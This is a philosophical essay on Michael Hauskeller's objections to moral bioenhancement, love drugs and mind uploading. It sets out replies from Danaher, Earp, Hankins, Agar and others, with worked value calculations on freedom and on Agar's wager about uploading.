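Some invented numbers can illustrate how this differs from Hauskeller's ranking. Suppose a forced good deed is worth 5 and a forced bad deed −5. Freedom doubles both figures, to 10 and −10, but is worth nothing if nobody uses it for either. Danaher then agrees with Hauskeller and the chaplain that forced goodness (5) is worth less than free goodness (10), but he denies that free wrongdoing (−10) is better than forced goodness. Hauskeller ranks people who do wrong without being free last. On Danaher's view, their deeds are less bad than the same deeds done freely, so Alex the free thug is the worst case. Courts judge in a similar way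 when they treat a person who acted under threat more leniently.

However, Danaher's view is more favourable to Hauskeller than it first appears, because Hauskeller's second world contains good deeds as well as bad ones. If people there freely do good eight times out of ten, the average value of a deed is 6, compared with 5 in the world where everyone must do good. If they do good only seven times out of ten, the average drops to 4, which is lower than in the forced world. The averages are equal when three in four deeds are good. So someone can accept that freedom has no value on its own and still prefer a free world with some wrongdoing in it.

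The result depends heavily on how serious the wrongdoing is. If each bad deed weighed ten times as much as each good one, more than 95 per cent of deeds would have to be good for the free world to be better. Danaher makes a similar point in his post when he asks whether a serial killer's freedom could outweigh a child's right not to be tortured. Hauskeller's ranking is plausible for lies, meanness and broken promises, and most people would not want a drug that made these impossible. But it is very hard to believe for the catastrophes that worry Persson and Savulescu.

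### Whether moral enhancement takes away freedom

This matters to moral bioenhancement only if the treatment removes freedom, and Danaher also denies that it does. Whether it does depends largely on what freedom is. Some philosophers hold that people act freely when they can respond to reasons, or when what they do fits their character and the desires they want to have. Alex is unfree in the second sense, since he is still violent by character and the nausea only stops him from acting on it. But a treatment could instead change what a person wants, or make her better at recognising moral reasons. A man who stops shouting at other drivers because he has begun to see them as people in a hurry like himself is not unfree in the way Alex is, even if a pill helped him to see it.

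Someone might also choose the treatment, as Odysseus chose to have his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Hauskeller replies that this would be like signing a contract to become a slave for life, because the earlier self, who is in effect another person, would dominate the later one. Danaher finds nothing alarming in this, because every important decision restricts what we can do later. A student who picks one university gives up courses and careers that others would have made possible. If a person really wants to do good after the treatment, Danaher does not see why her life should be any worse.

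The comparison with slavery also fails because slavery is bad in that someone else keeps giving the slave orders for their own benefit, and a past self can neither give orders nor benefit from the arrangement. Hauskeller would have a stronger case if he dropped the comparison and kept the point about irreversibility. A person who regrets her choice of university can leave, but a person who had permanently lost the ability to do wrong could not reconsider, even if her idea of wrong turned out to be mistaken.

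When other people make the decision, Danaher asks why their influence should be worse than that of genes, accidents and social background. He adds that moral education also rests on unequal power, and that we accept it because it helps children become the equals of the adults who teach them. Moral enhancement might do the same. The comparison is good but limited, because parents and teachers usually have to give children reasons, and teenagers can reject them. A treatment that improved someone's grasp of moral reasons would leave her able to reject the values of whoever prescribed it, but one that only installed a set of preferences might not. Hauskeller's worry about power would then be justified even if the preferences were good.

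Danaher's chapter appeared in *Moral Enhancement*, a collection that Hauskeller and Lewis Coyne edited from papers that began at a 2016 conference in Exeter. Hauskeller does not seem to have published a reply to the chapter.

### Love drugs

Drugs for love again raise the question of control, here within a couple. In *The Medicalization of Love* (2015), Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu argued that drugs to strengthen or weaken a couple's bond could do good or harm, depending on how their use developed. In one example, a couple called John and Lisa add oxytocin to the counselling sessions where they work on their communication. The drug would assist their love rather than create it by magic.

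In *Clipping the Angel's Wings* (2015), Hauskeller replies with a dilemma about love drugs much like the one he put to Persson and Savulescu. If the drugs work well, they will let us and, more importantly, others control human behaviour from the inside, more effectively than any earlier method. If you can decide whom people love, he writes, you have "really got them under your thumb". If the drugs give only a gentle push, we might as well carry on with therapy, wine, chocolate and sex. He thinks it would be very odd to set up a research programme and then have to make sure it did not succeed too well.

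In 2016, Earp and colleagues answered that a drug's effects can fall well between those of a piece of chocolate and mind control. Into the 1980s, some marriage therapists gave couples MDMA (ecstasy), apparently with good results in many cases. The practice ended when governments banned the drug because of its growing popularity at parties. Earp and his co-authors call the evidence preliminary, but they are confident that MDMA taken under a therapist's guidance would fall between the two extremes.

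Hauskeller could grant this and still worry about the next drug, since researchers who found a fairly effective one would presumably look for a better one. But he assumes too quickly that a drug that works well would give other people control over whoever takes it. A general anaesthetic puts a patient completely in the surgeon's power, yet nobody concludes that anaesthetics should be weak. Rules about who may use anaesthetics, and when, keep patients safe. A powerful love drug that a couple chose for themselves, and could stop taking, would give them more control over their lives. The danger comes from partners, families or governments who might pressure someone into taking it.

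Earp and his co-authors make a related point about deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes surgically implanted in the brain. It can help people with Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for severe depression and anorexia. Someone could misuse it to influence a person's thoughts, but Earp and his co-authors think a ban would be clumsy and recommend strict guidelines, limited access and harsh penalties for abuse. The comparison supports regulation in general, but it makes regulating love drugs look easier than it would be, because someone could easily slip a drug into a partner's drink but could not implant electrodes without the partner noticing.

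Their last answer is that medicine already affects love. They think it highly likely that common drugs such as SSRI antidepressants, propranolol for anxiety and the contraceptive pill affect relationships in ways few people recognise, some of them harmful. They would rather study these effects than do nothing. Hauskeller's dilemma is a weak objection to this, because a couple whose marriage is suffering from a side effect would surely want to know. But researchers could study existing drugs' side effects without trying to develop new drugs for love, so the answer supports only part of the programme he criticised.

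Earp and his co-authors accept that the technology could fall into the wrong hands or turn out much more powerful than expected, and they call for caution and careful regulation. No later reply from Hauskeller is known. His book *Mythologies of Transhumanism* came out the same year, but none of its chapter titles mentions love drugs or moral enhancement.

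## Uploading a mind

Uploading is meant to keep a person's thoughts and feelings while replacing her brain, but Hauskeller doubts that she would survive this. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012), he accepts that technicians may one day be able to scan a brain and build a working software model of it, but he questions whether the model would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

### The argument from functionalism

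The main argument for uploading rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it does, so that the right organisation in any material would have the same mind. Danaher sets it out in *Can We Upload Our Minds?* (2013), the first of two blog posts about Hauskeller's paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. It is possible to recreate a given set of functional relationships in any medium.
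2. A person's mind is simply a set of functional relationships between neurons and other parts of the brain.
3. It is therefore possible to recreate that mind in a computer.
4. It is therefore possible for the person to survive by uploading.

Danaher follows John Locke in taking a person to be a continuing subject of experience who is aware of herself over time. Hauskeller doubts premise 2, because a functional copy of a brain might have different experiences or none. He also denies that 4 follows from 3, because a mind exactly like mine might still belong to somebody else. Danaher agrees that this inference has a gap, noting that two prints of one photograph are still two things.

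### Whether the copy would have the same experiences

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China following instructions so that together they reproduced the workings of one brain. If functionalism is true, the population as a whole should then have a mind. Many people find this absurd, but Hauskeller does not think the absurdity refutes functionalism, since nobody has tried it. Searle thinks a mind depends on special causal powers of the living brain, and Hauskeller regards that as speculation too. He says the question is empirical and that we can settle it only by building an emulation and seeing what happens.

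Peter Hankins, in *Downloading Hauskeller*, a commentary on the paper at Conscious Entities, is unsure how anyone would test whether an emulation has experiences. An emulation of a talkative person would say that it was conscious whether or not it was. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, considers a smaller test, in which surgeons replace the part of your brain that does arithmetic and ask whether multiplying five by five feels any different. Even if you noticed no difference, the implant could be thinking or just passing its results to the rest of your mind. Hauskeller concludes that we have no reason to believe functionalism until we meet a mind in something other than a living body. If no observation could tell us that we had met one, then by his standard we would never have reason to believe functionalism, even if it were true.

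According to IEET, David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends uploading, thinks a functional copy would be conscious unless biological matter has some magical power to produce consciousness. But Searle's side doesn't need to claim that biology is magical, since a computer model of a volcano never erupts even though real volcanoes aren't magical. On the other hand, a commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* asked whether a simulation of arithmetic isn't also arithmetic. Thinking could resemble either case, and Hauskeller is right that nobody has shown which.

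Hauskeller also suggests that a copy might be conscious but have different experiences, though he admits this is perhaps unlikely. He draws an analogy with works of art, described by Jorge Luis Borges and the philosopher Arthur Danto, that match in every detail but differ in meaning because they are not about the same thing. Hankins accepts this for books, which get their meaning from people, but is not sure that it holds for brains, where meaning originates. The analogy is also weak because an upload's memory of a kitchen could feel exactly like the original person's, even if it were not really about the same kitchen.

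### Two readers of *Ulysses*

Even if the copy's experiences match mine, Hauskeller distinguishes a mind exactly like mine from my mind, just as two copies of a book are two books. A functionalist could answer that *Ulysses* is one novel however many copies exist, and that it survives when a copy burns, so a mind might survive the loss of a brain in the same way.

Hauskeller replies that the comparison leaves out the reader. He imagines two people reading *Ulysses* at the same pace, so absorbed that neither thinks of anything else. Their minds have the same contents, yet they still seem to be two different selves. He suggests that a self has a mind somewhat as a reader has a book, so two selves could have identical minds.

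Hankins doubts that two readers ever have identical thoughts, and notes that Hauskeller had just argued that the same symbols can differ in meaning. He still agrees that having the same thoughts need not make two people one person. Danaher sees a more serious limit in Hauskeller's claiming only that the case is conceivable. People can conceive of things that turn out to be impossible, as someone ignorant of chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen. If a self is just its stream of experience, then the two readers are one person for as long as they read, however odd that sounds. Hauskeller grants that his argument would then fail.

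Hauskeller takes the objection from Arnold Zuboff, who thinks that being a self is a single quality, the same in every mind. Hauskeller replies that, if so, uploading is needless, because I will live on in everyone else anyway. This reply works against Zuboff but not against the narrower view that each distinct stream of experience is a distinct self. On that view I don't live on in my neighbour, but I might live on in an upload that continued my stream. A 2023 defence of uploading published by Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, similarly treats identity as something abstract that physical objects can instantiate but do not contain.

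Hauskeller would do better with a case that doesn't require identical thoughts. Suppose the scan leaves a woman's brain unharmed and her upload wakes in the next room. Within a second the two are looking at different walls, so even on the narrower view they are now two selves. If someone proposed to kill the woman painlessly a minute later, the upload's survival would hardly console her. A defender could reply that she survives as the upload provided the scan destroys her brain at once. Her survival would then depend on how quickly the scan destroys her brain, which is hard to believe.

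### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and prominent advocate of uploading, tells a story about a man called Jack who gets cochlear implants, then image-processing and memory implants, and finally replaces his whole brain with electronics. Jack is obviously still Jack after the early implants, and Kurzweil sees no later point at which he could have become somebody else.

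Hauskeller answers that arguments of this form deny the reality of change. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but eventually there is no heap. Some changes are also sudden, as when water cooled one degree at a time turns to ice. A self might survive many replacements and then disappear. In *Can we upload our minds?*, the second of his posts, Danaher (2013) accepts that these examples refute any general rule that what survives one step will survive the next. But the body replaces most of its cells without replacing the person, and he thinks that to rule out survival, one would have to regard certain brain cells as magical.

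Freezing is an imperfect comparison because we can see it happen, while Jack would behave just as before. But his behaviour doesn't prove that he is still there. Agar compares the process to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. If electronics cannot think, Jack's mind would shrink as the implants took over its functions, and he would not notice.

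In Peter Hankins's own example of gradual loss, someone overlays a picture of him, line by line, with one of his identical evil twin, Retep. Nobody can tell when it stops being a picture of Peter, but at the end it is a picture of Retep. The example helps less with Jack's case than it seems to, because Retep is someone else from the start. Jack's implants do not come from another person, so whether together they make another person is still an open question.

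Hauskeller's best reply to Kurzweil is that Jack's last step differs from the others. A cochlear implant works with a living brain, but in the last step technicians scan that brain and store the information in a computer. We therefore can't infer from the earlier steps whether Jack would survive being copied. This reply does not rule out uploading by replacing neurons one at a time, the method in which Chalmers has most confidence.

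### Information and the body

Danaher says that Hauskeller does not argue that his worries are probable. But in the conclusion of his preprint, Hauskeller calls it "very likely" that the final step would end the self. He reasons that only information can be copied, and that the self is not information.

He thinks people who deny this have revived the dualism of René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. They regard the mind as software that can leave one machine and run on another. But a functionalist does not believe in a second substance. A tune can be played on a piano and then on a violin without being a substance separate from the instruments. The charge of dualism is fairer when it concerns the word "transfer". Patrick Hopkins, in a conference abstract quoted in The New Atlantis, argued that transhumanists treat the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul".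 If technicians only copy a pattern, nothing travels from the brain to the computer, and it is unclear why anyone should think the person has moved there.

Hauskeller also argues that awareness is not information but "a particular way in which information is processed". A functionalist can agree, because a good emulation would reproduce the brain's way of processing information as well as its memories. Hauskeller adds that electronic circuits process information differently. They do, but he would have to show that the difference matters to consciousness, and he has already said that we don't know whether it does.

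Hauskeller's last argument is that a person is more than a mind or a brain. He says that I still exist when I am unconscious, and that I laugh, not my brain. Damage to the brain harms the mind, but he argues that this does not prove the brain produces the mind, since painting a window black stops us seeing through it although the window does not produce our sight. Hankins replies that Hauskeller now sounds like a dualist himself. Events outside a blocked window carry on, but someone who is knocked out does not wake to find that her thoughts continued. Hauskeller claims only that the brain *could* be like a window, but this difference makes that look unlikely.

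Hauskeller's claim about the body doesn't depend on the window. He writes that we love people partly for how they hold a knife or sip their tea, and that an upload would be at best a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". That is a good reason not to want life as a bare program, and it gives more substance to his complaint that transhumanists feel contempt for the body. But Danaher notes that an upload could act through machinery that replicates a human body. Hauskeller also begins with implants that let people control devices by thought after losing all feeling and movement in their limbs and torso. These people have lost much of their bodily life, but nobody doubts that they are the same selves or that others can love them.

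### Agar's wager

Danaher thinks Hauskeller's doubts are most useful to someone deciding whether to upload. Agar, who accepts moderate but not radical enhancement, had already argued how such a person should decide. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to bet on God's existence. Agar argues that uploading brings a longer and more intelligent life if computers can think, but is suicide if they cannot. He thinks that even someone 80 per cent confident that computers can think should refuse to upload.

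Suppose death has a value of 0. Let *p* be the chance that the upload is conscious and is you, *U* the value of your life as an upload, and *L* the value of the life you would have if you refused. Uploading is then the better bet only if *p* × *U* is greater than *L*. Hauskeller's doubts lower *p*. If, to use invented figures, there is an 80 per cent chance that the upload is conscious and a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be you, *p* falls to 40 per cent.

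| Situation | *L* | *p* | *U* | *p* × *U* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, upload's life slightly better | 100 | 80% | 110 | 88 | Refuse |
| The same, with the doubt about the self | 100 | 40% | 110 | 44 | Refuse |
| Healthy, upload's life vastly better | 100 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | Upload |
| Terminally ill | 2 | 40% | 110 | 44 | Upload |

Agar argues that people who can upload will be in the position of the first two rows. They will probably have treatments that keep their bodies healthy for centuries, so they would lose a great deal by dying. He also thinks they would gain little from uploading. Most people prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million buys most of what they want. A vastly more intelligent being might even stop caring about its children.

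In *Should We Upload Our Minds?* (2011), Danaher wondered whether it is always enough for Agar's argument that death would be much worse than refusing to upload and a successful upload not much better. It is not, because Agar also needs a substantial risk of failure. If refusing were worth 100, death 0 and a successful upload 110, a 99 per cent chance of success would give uploading an expected value of 108.9. Neil Levy objected similarly in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that we cannot avoid every action that might kill us, because too many actions might. According to Danaher's *Is Mind-Uploading Existentially Risky?* (2014), Agar conceded in *On the Irrationality of Mind-Uploading* (2012) that the size of the risk matters, but held that disagreement among informed philosophers makes it large enough. Agar is fairly sure that physicalism is true, for example, but he wouldn't bet his life on it for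 a small cash prize.

Hauskeller commented on the wager in his review of *Humanity's End*, which the LessWrong discussion quotes. He called the idea of uploading "ludicrous" and Agar's objection reasonable but oddly presented. He pointed out that refusing to upload is not a safe bet, because people with mortal bodies die anyway, and he found it "curiously techno-optimistic" to count on life extension. Danaher objected in the same discussion that Agar only needs life extension to be likelier than successful uploading. But even if life extension was likely to arrive first, it does not help a dying woman if it hasn't arrived. Danaher made much the same point in 2014, and Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill. Hauskeller correctly identified what matters most, the value of the life one would otherwise have. Danaher says he would not bet on surviving an upload, but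 would have nothing to lose if he were about to die.

### Identity as a social matter

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that whether a person survives uploading depends largely on other people. Their main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists identified a two-year-old boy as the reincarnation of the thirteenth Dalai Lama, whose disciples raised him in the role. Their teaching shaped his idea of who he was, and the community's belief gives him his position. Bamford and Danaher expect uploads to depend on similar acceptance, which would come more easily if the change were gradual and the new body looked like the old one.

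Bamford and Danaher list Hauskeller's paper among their references but do not discuss it. In it he had already said that whether we regard someone as the same self has "nothing to do with" whether they are. The Dalai Lama example does not refute him, because Bamford and Danaher do not believe in reincarnation. On their own view, a boy can take on a dead man's role and sincerely believe he is that man without the dead man's experience having continued. Sim Bamford takes the stronger view that there is no fact about identity beyond what people believe. That would answer Hauskeller, but the example gives no argument for it, and Danaher suspects that the social account misses something. The account is a better reply to Hauskeller's claim that nobody could love an upload or recognise themselves as one, since both depend partly on how other people treat the upload.

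Hauskeller is not known to have replied to Danaher, Hankins or the social account, though he returned to the subject in Spark Dialog's podcast *Mind Uploading*.

All this assumes that people who want to upload want to survive. Hankins suspects that some would rather be replaced by someone with their memories and character than survive with a stranger's memories and character. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) suggests that transhumanists could give up the hope of their own survival and defend their project on other grounds. Hauskeller's argument about the self would not apply to such a project, but the project would no longer offer anyone an escape from death.
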